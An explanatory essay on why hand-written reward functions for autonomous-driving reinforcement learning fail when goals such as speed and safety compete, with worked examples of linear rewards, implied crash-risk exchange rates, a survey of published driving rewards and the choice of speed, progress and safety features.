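# Why hand-written reward functions fail when goals compete, and how the choice of features limits what a reward can express

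## Rewards, features and weights: the highway example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function, and an engineer usually writes it by hand. This is easy for some tasks, such as video games that already keep score. Driving has no built-in score, so an engineer who wants a car to drive well must combine speed, safety, comfort and consideration for other road users into one number for each action, even though these goals often conflict.

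Reinforcement learning assumes that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) quotes this assumption, called the "reward hypothesis", from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Even if the hypothesis is true, somebody still has to find the right signal.

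### A car on a three-lane highway

A car is driving on a straight highway with three lanes and moderate traffic. Its *state* describes its lane, its speed, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles at a given moment. An *action* is something the car can do next, such as steer into the left lane or slow down. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so that in the same state the car overtakes seven times in ten and otherwise stays in its lane. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a single drive. Other drivers are unpredictable, so the same policy produces a different trajectory on each drive.

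The reward function R gives a number to each step of the drive, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the trajectory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars, uses this sum without discounting. Other researchers give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it could produce, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy with the highest possible value.

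Researchers often try out such algorithms in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. Its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, gives this formula for most of the simulated roads:

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

Here v is the car's speed, *collision* is 1 if the car has hit something and 0 otherwise, and a and b are two coefficients. A companion page, Farama Foundation's *Highway*, lists the default settings. The speed reward rises from zero at 20 metres per second to its maximum at 30, so a car at 25 gets half the maximum. A crash adds −1, and driving on the right adds a small reward.

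The maintainers call choosing a reward that yields realistic driving a challenging problem and say they do not address it. They justify their short formula by arguing that a safe following distance needs no term of its own. Because the car ahead could brake at any time, they expect a car that learns to avoid collisions to learn to keep its distance. They also keep every reward at or above zero. A crash ends the drive, so if each step of ordinary driving earned a negative reward, crashing early could give the highest total reward.

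### Easy to say in English

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng observe that a highway driver trades off many goals, such as keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and any pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving would need a weight for each goal, to set exactly how much of one the driver should give up for another. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently write down the reward for "driving well", so they proposed learning the weights from a person's driving.

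The goal is often easy to state in English, but a learning algorithm can use it only as a function of the problem's states. A footnote gives the example of "personal happiness", which is perhaps all that a driver maximises. On a highway, that happiness would have to be written as a function of lanes, speeds and gaps.

Abbeel and Ng support their view that this is a serious barrier with conversations with engineers in industry and their own experience on several robots. These people are well placed to judge, but a recent experiment comes closer to a measurement. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a large language model (Gemini 3) an English description of what a fleet of self-driving cars should achieve on a highway and asked it to write the reward function as code. They already had the correct formula, so they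 checked whether the model's function ranked 500 simulated drives in the same order as the formula did. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the correct formula was just the average speed of all vehicles, the model scored 0.94 from a description like one a careful person might write and 1.00 from a much more detailed one. When the correct formula traded speed against following distance and smooth acceleration, the scores were 0.27 and 0.17 respectively.

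Another language model wrote the detailed description with the formula in view, and included the fact that the following-distance term carries a tenth of the weight of the others. But the description left out some numbers. It has "a minimum safe threshold" for the gap where the formula has one second, and "a defined comfort limit" where the formula has an acceleration of 0.1. Omissions like these may explain part of the failure, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

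The model did not always fail when goals competed. A reward for pandemic policy that balanced critical cases against the strictness and stability of lockdowns scored 0.68 and 0.58. A reward for insulin treatment that balanced drug costs against emergencies scored 0.79 and 0.84. Each score is an average of only three runs.

People without AI training also do better than one might expect, at least on small problems. Rani and colleagues asked them to specify objectives either as goals (the end state they wanted) or as rewards. They did about equally well with both, although they strongly preferred goals. However, the tasks involved no chance, and a reward counted as correct if the intended behaviour was among the best available under it. Finding a reward that produces one given run is much easier than finding one that ranks every possible drive correctly, so the result is compatible with what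 Abbeel and Ng admitted about themselves.

### The linear reward

To get from desiderata to a formula, Abbeel and Ng give each desideratum a *feature*: a number, computed from the state, that stands for it. One feature might be 1 when the car has just collided and 0 otherwise, another might be 1 in the middle lane. They scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and write the list of k features as φ(s). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, which makes it a *linear reward*:

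R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The weights w are fixed numbers, positive for things the designer wants and negative for things to avoid. The reward is linear in the features, but a feature can be any function of the state, such as the square of the distance from the lane centre.

Before Abbeel and Ng's work, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a paper by Ng and Stuart Russell on inferring rewards from observed behaviour, used this form as a linear approximation for state spaces too large to list. Such sums are still in everyday use. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds together terms for progress along the lane and speed as a share of 80 km/h, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final bonus for completing the route or penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

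A linear reward has a convenient property. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π and E for the average over its trajectories. Then:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]  (the definition of value)

= E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ]  (putting in the weighted sum)

= w · E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] = w · μ(π)  (taking out w, which is the same at every step)

The list μ(π) contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature when the car follows that policy. These k totals are enough to calculate the policy's value under any weights, so two policies with equal totals have equal values under every choice of weights, even if a passenger could easily tell them apart.

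Small numbers make this concrete. Let *speed* run from 0 at the bottom of the permitted range to 1 at the top. Let *middle* be 1 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere, and let *close* be 1 when the car is less than two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Set γ = 0.9. A feature that averages x at every step then has a discounted total of x · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10x. Suppose that an overtaking policy averages 0.9 on speed, is in the middle lane 40% of the time and follows closely 50% of the time, while a cruising policy averages 0.6 on speed, with 90% and 10% for the other two. If these averages hold at every step, the feature expectations are:

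| Policy | Speed | Middle | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Cruising | 6 | 9 | 1 |

With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.1 for the middle lane and −0.2 for close following, the values are:

Overtaking: 0.5 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.9

Cruising: 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.7

The overtaking policy scores higher. If the weight on close following changes from −0.2 to −0.3 and everything else stays the same, overtaking falls to 3.4, cruising falls only to 3.6, and the ranking reverses. The two policies tie at −0.25. If these were the only two policies available, the trained car would tailgate half the time with a weight of −0.2 and a tenth of the time with −0.3. Very few drivers could say which weight is right. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number would change neither ranking, since only their proportions matter here.

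### What to measure, how much it counts, how to combine

A designer who writes such a reward decides what to measure (the features), how much each measurement counts (the weights) and how to combine the results into one number (so far, by adding). The single word "reward" makes these three decisions easy to confuse, but any one of them can be wrong while the other two are right. Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call driving a multiattribute problem, in which someone has to identify everything that matters, put a number on each item and then combine the numbers. Their list includes progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car.

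Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, separated some of these errors by deliberately misspecifying rewards. They trained policies on a *proxy reward*, the reward a designer might write down, and scored them on the *true reward*, what the designer wanted. In their traffic simulations, the designer wanted short commutes and gentle acceleration. Penalizing lane changes too little, an error of weight alone, lowered the true reward. So did replacing commute time with the seemingly equivalent average speed of all vehicles, an error in what the designer measures. Where a ramp joins the highway, policies with larger neural networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down for it, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck and the average commute got longer.

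Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated tasks, and four of them did not lower the true reward. One of those four had too small a penalty on acceleration.

Sometimes a reward lacks a measurement it needs. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) starts from a highway reward that combines safe speed with avoiding other vehicles, and treats it as faulty because it has no penalty for lane changes. The simulated user in the experiment objects to more than two lane changes in any five steps. No choice of weights for the two existing terms can express this objection, because a car that weaves gets the same reward as one that stays in its lane if both drive at the same speed and neither crashes.

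Designers seem to question how they combine the terms less than any other decision. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports, following earlier work, that most driving rewards compute separate terms and merge them into one number, which discards context and any order of priority among the terms. Merging can go wrong even when the terms look sensible. One example is the traffic formula that the language model failed to reproduce, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took from Pan and colleagues. It adds a speed score between 0 and 1, a penalty for short gaps and a penalty for harsh acceleration, but in a collision the whole sum is replaced with zero. In English this sounds strict, since a crash means that the attempt counts for nothing.

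Now suppose that all traffic moves at half the target speed, for a score of 0.5. Ten controlled cars each follow half a second behind the vehicle in front, which subtracts 0.5, and their average acceleration is 0.4, which subtracts 0.3. The reward for the step is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.3, whereas a collision would have given 0. On that step, a crash therefore scores higher than slow, closely spaced traffic, although each measurement is reasonable and the weights may be too. Whether a trained policy would exploit this depends on how often such steps occur. The highway-env package rules out such exploitation by forbidding negative rewards.

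## Weights as exchange rates between speed and safety

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between every pair of goals. In the highway example, each step of close following subtracted 0.2 from the reward and the speed feature added up to 0.5, so a car that closes up on the vehicle in front keeps the same reward if its speed feature rises by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If that feature rises from 0 to 1 as speed increases from 20 to 30 metres per second, as in highway-env, the car has to drive 4 metres per second faster to offset the penalty. With a close-following weight of −0.3, it has to drive 6 metres per second faster. Knox and colleagues list eight driving goals, and eight weights fix an exchange rate for each of the 28 possible pairs, including pairs the designer never thought to compare.

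Exchange rates like these are hard to set by introspection. Knox and colleagues point out that people struggle to score drives in a way that is consistent with utility theory, the formal account of rational choice, but often find it easy to say which of two drives is better. A designer can use these comparisons to check the scores.

### What a crash costs

Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers, up to 1 for a completed trip, and a crash ends the trip and subtracts c. A parked car scores 0, and a car that crashes halfway scores 0.5 − c. With c = 0.3, the crash scores 0.2, so a car that is certain to crash halfway still scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Any c below 0.5 has this fault.

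A larger c gets that comparison right, but it still implies some crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and suppose that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. Driving and parking tie when:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (0.5 − c) = 0

p / (1 − p) = c − 0.5

The left-hand side of the second line is the number of completed trips per crash. The trip that ends in the crash adds another half trip, so at the break-even point the car covers c trip lengths per crash. If each trip is L kilometres long, this means one crash every c × L kilometres. If the car crashes less often than this, driving scores higher than parking.

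On 10 km trips, a crash penalty of c = 1 breaks even at one crash every 10 km, even though it sounds severe for one crash to cancel a whole successful trip. A penalty of 10 breaks even at one crash every 100 km. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between crashes needs c = 50,000, or c = 500,000 if the trips are only 1 km long. Someone weighing a crash against a completed trip seems unlikely to arrive at 50,000 unaided, or to know to multiply it by ten for trips a tenth as long.

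The crash penalty c also determines how much extra crash risk is worth taking to go faster. Arriving scores 1 and crashing scores 0.5 − c, so crashing instead of arriving lowers the reward by c + 0.5. If driving faster adds 0.01 to the value of a trip, it raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than 0.01 / (c + 0.5) to the probability of a crash. That limit is one extra crash in 150 trips when c = 1 and one in five million when c = 50,000.

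### Nine published rewards

Knox and colleagues calculated these implied exchange rates for the rewards in their review. They searched the leading robotics and machine-learning venues for every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, added some from respected driving-research venues, and ended up with 19. They chose 10 of these arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive. In another, collisions appear to be impossible, which left nine rewards to test.

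The first test compares a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip. Knox and colleagues presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders would choose the parked car.

Their second test finds the *indifference point*, a general version of the break-even calculation above. It rests on an axiom of utility theory called continuity. Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some probability p at which a rational person is indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the good one with probability p and the bad one otherwise. If G is the return of a drive, the equation is:

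G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes)

Parking is a sensible middle outcome because the car can always do it, and people sometimes refuse to drive, for example in very bad weather. After solving for p, one converts it into kilometres per crash as before.

To get the returns, Knox and colleagues assumed that the driving was otherwise excellent, with the highest available reward for speed and no avoidable penalties. Where a paper gave too little information about the length of a trip, they assumed 1 km. These are the results:

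| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives | Break-even, km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short drives among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Town driving, CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
| Town driving, speed reward with a limit | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | none |
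| Town driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | none |
| Town driving with a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none |

(For the crash in the first row, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The value of −2,342 follows from the formula and fits the indifference point they report.)

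In seven of the nine reward functions, the crash scores higher than the parked car, so there is no break-even point. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, the count is six of eight.

Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with a human standard. American law lets sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive and forbids anyone to drive drunk, so the risk that society accepts should lie somewhere between the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for sober drivers of that age and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more, which comes to roughly one crash per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this. Even under the strictest, driving breaks even with parking at 2,000 times the drunk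 teenagers' crash rate.

The comparison is crude, because a simulator counts bumps that nobody would report to the police and the multiplier of 37 is itself an estimate. A gap of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for such errors. But one row of the table depends heavily on an assumption. The reward for town driving with a motion planner penalises the difference between the car's speed and its desired speed, and the calculation holds the desired speed at 60 km/h while the car stands still for six minutes. That alone takes about 6,000 points off the parked car's score. According to the description of this reward, however, the car's own actions set the desired speed. If the parked car lowered it to nearly zero, it would score up to about 2,290, mostly for keeping its distance from other vehicles. That is far more than the crash scores, but it is also more than the 550 for arriving, so the reward would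 still be faulty, though in a different way.

Even a tiny crash penalty is enough to teach a car to avoid crashes if it can do so without giving up anything else, so a low penalty does not mean that the trained car will crash at the break-even rate. The survey is also only indirect evidence that people cannot state these exchange rates, because it does not report that the designers were asked what risk they considered acceptable. They may have chosen weights because training worked with them, a practice discussed in the section on trial and error. The survey does show that experts published weights implying exchange rates that hardly anyone would defend for a real car. The reviewed papers are now several years old, but similar reward terms are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties and speed control among the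 most frequent terms in work with the CARLA simulator.

### CARLA's reward, term by term

*CARLA* (2017) introduced that simulator, an open-source model of urban driving, together with a reward made of five weighted terms. Knox and colleagues give it in this form:

r = Δd − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo + 0.05 Δv

Δ means the change since the previous step, d is progress along the route in metres, c is collision damage, s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane, and v is speed in km/h. Because each term is a change, the sum over a whole drive depends only on each quantity's first and last values.

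Take a 1 km route and a car that accelerates to 60 km/h, drives perfectly for 500 metres and then has the worst possible collision, which leaves it entirely in the opposite lane:

Progress: 500 × 1 = 500

Speed: 60 × 0.05 = 3

Damage: 1 × (−0.00002) = −0.00002

Sidewalk: 0 × (−2) = 0

Opposite lane: 1 × (−2) = −2

Total: 501.00

The parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives safely scores 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. The crash and the swerve together subtract only as much as two metres of progress would add, and almost all of that penalty is for being in the wrong lane.

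Units may explain a weight as small as 0.00002, which looks like a mistake. The first calculation assumes that damage runs from 0 to 1, but CARLA's *Measurements*, a documentation page for an early version of the simulator, gives collision intensity in kilogram-metres per second. If the reward used that unit, a 1,500 kg car brought to a stop from 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) would register about 25,000, and the penalty would be 0.5. That is 25,000 times the penalty in the first calculation, but it is still very small for a total wreck, equal to half a metre of progress. The crash would score 500.5, still far above the parked car's 0. Nobody can tell from the weight alone which calculation is right.

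### Cars that never move

The obvious remedy is a much larger penalty for crashes. Knox and colleagues discuss an objection that if the penalty is too large, a car that cannot yet drive well enough may learn to stay still.

Cars trained only to avoid collisions can learn to barely move. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its own reward for driving in CARLA with fourteen others, one of which only penalizes collisions. Cars trained on that reward with two different learning algorithms averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h in tests and never completed a route without a collision. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a car on the same kind of reward, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, in traffic that also included pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. The car averaged 0.45 km/h and covered about a metre and a half per test drive. It had only 0.07 collisions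 per drive, which would look excellent without the speed and distance figures.

These rewards give the car nothing for going somewhere. When a collision subtracts 1 and everything else is worth 0, the highest possible return is 0, and a parked car gets it every time. This would be equally true if the penalty were a thousandth of a point or a million points, so the size of the penalty had little to do with the result.

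Other results from Wasif and colleagues fit this explanation. The LORD reward, which penalises scenes that resemble a verbal description of danger, produced an average speed of 0.17 km/h. LORD-Speed, which also rewards speed, averaged 18.9 km/h and completed 67% of its test drives without a collision. When Wasif and colleagues removed the part of their own reward that covers speed, lane position, heading and stability, the average fell from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h. One baseline fits less well, because it rewards progress and overtaking and penalises collisions but averaged only 1.25 km/h, so rewarding movement is not always enough. All these figures are averages over three training runs, and they come from papers written mainly to show that a new method beats the old ones.

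A car can also drive fast under a sizeable collision penalty. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a reward that subtracts 200 for a collision and adds the car's forward speed at every step, with a desired speed of 8 metres per second. A collision therefore cancels the speed reward from 25 steps at the desired speed. Driving one metre per second faster makes up for a collision after 200 steps, or 20 seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second, as it usually does in CARLA work. Baselines based on this design were the fastest cars in both comparisons. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the car averaged 24 km/h and had a collision on every second drive, at an average of 16 km/h. This would be expected if the collision penalty were too small relative to the speed reward, but a car that had not learned to avoid collisions would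 look much the same.

The baselines are therefore weak evidence about large penalties themselves. The objection is more serious for a car that is still learning. At the start of training, a car may crash on nine trips out of ten. In the worked example, parking then scores higher than driving once c exceeds about 0.61. With c = 50,000, parking scores higher until the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in 50,000. This ranking is correct, since nobody should let such an unsafe car drive, but the car can't learn to drive better if it stays parked.

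Knox and colleagues suggest either starting training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or keeping the true penalty as the definition of the task but training with a smaller one at first and raising it as the car improves. The formula from the worked example limits how fast the penalty can rise, because driving scores higher than parking only while c × L is less than the distance the car currently covers per crash. On 10 km trips, a car that covers 100 km per crash can train with any c below 10. Once it covers 10,000 km per crash, c can go up to 1,000. Because training ends with the true penalty, the smaller early penalties do not change which policies are best. This is a reasonable plan, but Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they leave it to future work to show that cars can learn from a reward with the right crash penalty.

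### Endings, time limits and discounting

The designer's collision penalty may be only a small part of the reward a car loses by crashing. If a crash ends the drive, the car also loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. The reward for town driving with a target speed, in the table above, gives at most 1 per step and subtracts 1 when a drive ends in failure. With its discount factor of 0.99, a car that would otherwise have continued perfectly loses 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in discounted future reward. The crash therefore lowers the car's discounted total by about 101, including the written penalty of 1.

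Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty from three rewards but still ended the drive when the car hit another vehicle. For a reward that favours smooth driving and gives a constant amount per step, the share of training drives with a collision hardly changed, from 0.817 to 0.813. The share fell from 0.407 to 0.170 for the second reward and rose from 0.190 to 0.230 for their own. The before and after figures measure different things, because without the penalty, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist no longer ended the drive, and the later figures cover only collisions with vehicles. The first result suggests that the penalty had very little effect under that reward, but it would be risky to conclude more.

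The break-even point also depends on the time limit, which affects how much a parked car loses. The intersection reward in the table subtracts 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. With a limit of 20 seconds, a car that waits until time runs out loses 1, and the break-even point is 0.11 km per crash. The same researchers used a limit of 60 seconds when the car's view was blocked. Waiting then loses 3, and if nothing else changes, the break-even point drops to about 0.05 km, so the same weights make crashes about twice as acceptable. In the reward for short drives among pedestrians, even a successful drive scores −31, which beats parking only because a car parked for the full two minutes loses 120. Because parking loses so much, a collision penalty of more than 2,000 points can still put the break-even point at one crash per kilometre.

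Raising a penalty does not change which of two behaviors scores higher if both incur it. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020) gives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure at the end of a scenario. In one of its two settings, the car also earns 0.1 for each tenth of the route. If a car that never moves counts as a failure, it scores −1, while a car that crashes halfway scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Changing the penalty for failure from −1 to −1,000 would still leave the crashing car 0.5 ahead, because both cars would receive the penalty.

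Discounting reduces the penalty for a collision more the further ahead the collision is. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as part of the learning method for tasks that have an end. But nearly all the papers they examined used it, and it changes what the trained car responds to. At 60 km/h, the 10 km trip lasts 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second. With γ = 0.99, a collision ten seconds ahead counts for 37% of its full penalty, and one a minute ahead counts for about a quarter of one percent. At the start of the trip, a collision at the halfway point is five minutes away and counts for less than one part in ten trillion.

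Normal driving earns 1/6,000 per step, or about 0.017 in total after discounting. Even with c = 50,000, a certain collision more than two and a half minutes ahead subtracts less than that, so driving towards it scores higher than parking. The penalty still gives the car a strong reason to brake for a lorry ten seconds away, but it barely affects whether the car sets out at all, which is the decision the parked-car test examines.

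The length of a time step also affects how much future events count. The roundabout reward applies its discount of 0.99 once every 0.4 seconds, so its planning horizon is four times as long as it would be with steps of 0.1 seconds. In another of the nine rewards, γ is 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds, so a collision one second away counts for only 35% as much as an immediate one.

### Prices in dollars

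Designers would not have to invent prices that others had already measured. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of a drive in money, as the change in expected net profit for everyone concerned. Things without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them. Since every term would be in the same unit, the designer could add them up without choosing weights.

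Such a price exists for deaths. The *value of a statistical life* is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million as the current American figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. Knox and colleagues cite the 2020 figure, $11.6 million. The department also publishes values for travel time, with special rates for walking and waiting, so the government has put a price on speed as well as safety.

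In the worked example, suppose that a 10 km trip is worth $10 to the passenger after costs, and that every crash kills one person. Then c is $14.2 million divided by $10, or 1.42 million, and driving breaks even with parking at one death per 14.2 million km. The weight is calculated from dollar values, so nobody has to guess it. This approach can also penalize a dented bumper less than a death, which a single collision penalty cannot do.

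The break-even point depends on the value of the trip. If the passenger would pay $20, it falls to one death per 7.1 million km. This is defensible, since an urgent trip may justify more risk, but traffic law does not usually work that way. Drunk driving, for example, is illegal even when the driver is in a hurry. A designer who accepts a fixed safety standard like this would have to impose it separately.

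The official price also changes over time. Gribbin (2008), in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, records that the department began with $2.5 million in 1993. By 2012 the figure was $9.1 million, and the department has since adjusted it for prices and real incomes using a method it adopted in 2013. Even so, a published figure with a known method is much easier to challenge than a weight a programmer typed in.

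Other desiderata may have no price to look up. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is frightened because the car brakes later than expected, although the car was never in danger. A designer could ask passengers to rate their rides or track whether they use the service again, but neither gives a price for each late braking. Breaking the law is hard to price for a different reason, because the penalties include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison time. A fine for dangerous driving may also count harm that the collision term already covers.

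Knox and colleagues know of rewards expressed in currency for stock trading and tax collection but none for autonomous driving, so there are no results on how such a car would behave. Using currency would probably help most with the trade-off between travel time and fatal crashes, since official prices exist for both. It would not remove the problems with time limits and discounting. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a death priced at $14.2 million and five minutes ahead is discounted to about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

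## Choosing features for speed, safety and lane position

Before putting a price on speed or safety, a designer has to measure it, and there are several ways to do so. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and lists which of them use each kind of reward term. Counting the papers on its lists gives:

| Reward term | Papers |
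|---|---|
| Collision | 72 |
| Speed, or closeness to a target speed | 59 |
| Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading relative to the lane | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Progress towards the goal | 14 |
| Crossing a lane marking | 5 |
| Distance to nearby obstacles | 3 |

The reward functions in two papers also penalise a short time to collision. Most of these researchers penalise crashes, but very few penalise coming close to one. Speed terms are four times as common as progress terms, although passengers presumably care more about arriving than about speed itself.

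### Speed and progress

The simplest feature for speed is the speedometer reading, v. It has no upper limit, so a car rewarded with v at every step has a reason to exceed the speed limit. A designer can cap the feature at the legal limit or make it fall above some target speed. The roundabout reward in the survey by Knox and colleagues uses min(v, 10 − v), with v in metres per second. This feature peaks at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), drops to zero at 10 and is negative above that.

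Suppose that a car drives 1 km at a steady speed, with ten steps per second. The table gives the reward per step, with the total for the kilometre in brackets:

| Feature | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 5 (10,000) | 10 (10,000) | 15 (10,000) |
| min(v, 10) | 5 (10,000) | 10 (10,000) | 10 (6,667) |
| min(v, 10 − v) | 5 (10,000) | 0 (0) | −5 (−3,333) |

In the first row, rewarding raw speed on a fixed route doesn't by itself favor faster driving, because a car that drives twice as fast gets twice the reward per step for half as many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted totals in that row are about 500, 1,000 and 1,500, so the fastest car wins. A time limit or a small penalty per step has a similar effect. The same feature can therefore encourage fast driving in one training setup and have almost no effect in another.

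Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out two more faults. Designers who use a target speed usually fix it at the speed limit, whatever the traffic and weather, so a car that sensibly slows down on a wet road loses reward. A car also earns reward for speed or distance travelled even if it is driving away from its destination.

Measuring progress along the road towards the destination solves the second problem. Straight-line distance is a poor substitute because a car may have to drive away from a destination across a river to reach a bridge. The reward should also subtract as much for moving back as it adds for moving forward. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which a system moves in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly and never reaches the goal. If the reward is the reduction in remaining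 route length, the rewards over a full circle add up to zero.

Bonuses for particular manoeuvres can create similar loopholes. A highway reward in the same survey gives 0.5 for overtaking a vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for changing lanes, so pulling out, passing and pulling back in earns a net reward of zero. But a car that stays in the outer lane could drop back and pass the same vehicle repeatedly, earning 0.5 each time and losing only some of its speed reward. It is unclear whether a trained car would learn to do this. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed them in testing and adjusted the rewards.

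Even route progress has a less obvious fault, which Knox and colleagues found when they tried to write the feature themselves. Their candidate is the share of the route covered in each step:

progress = (route left before the step − route left after it) / (whole route)

(They print the two lengths in the opposite order, which would make driving forwards negative.) The shares add up to 1 over a successful trip. A car that always stops halfway gets 0.5 on every trip. A car that completes half of its trips and never sets out on the others also averages 0.5, because it gets 1 for each completed trip and 0 for the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer a ride service that cancels half the time to one that always leaves them halfway to work.

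The feature fails because it gives every metre the same value. Rewarding the square of the share covered by the end of the trip would fix this comparison, since the first car would get 0.25 and the second would still average 0.5. But being left halfway would still score higher than staying at home, which many passengers would prefer. A feature that records only whether the car arrived would treat stopping 50 metres short the same as never leaving. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is usually least useful when it is far from both the start and the destination. How much worse it is depends on information the car is unlikely to have, such as whether a passenger going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or a snack.

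Averaging speed over many vehicles can also hide a long delay for one of them. In Pan and colleagues' ramp experiment, average speed rose while the average commute got longer. Suppose that ten cars are on the main road, one is on the ramp, and each has 1,200 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, everyone slows to 24 metres per second and arrives in 50 seconds. If it waits, the other ten drive at 30 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. The average speed while it waits is 300 / 11 = 27.3 metres per second, up from 24. But if the ramp car waits five minutes and then drives for 40 seconds, the average commute rises from 50 to 67 seconds. The two averages diverge because a stopped car counts as zero speed however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing.

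### Safety

The usual safety feature is a collision flag, like the one in highway-env's formula. It is easy to read, and a simulator can compute it exactly. But it doesn't distinguish a slow bump against a post from a fast collision with a pedestrian, or a near miss from a careful drive.

A designer can address the first fault by measuring how bad the crash was. Simulators can report collision damage, but Abouelazm and colleagues note in their review that it is extremely difficult to calculate on a real road. The car's own speed is easier to obtain. One reward they cite gives −x · (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where x is a constant and v is the speed in metres per second. The penalty for hitting something at 10 metres per second is then 67 times the penalty at 1. Squaring the speed makes physical sense because kinetic energy also grows with the square of speed. With this formula, braking reduces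 the penalty even when the car can no longer avoid the collision. The formula still ignores what the car hits, so a designer who wants to treat pedestrians differently has to add a separate penalty for hitting them.

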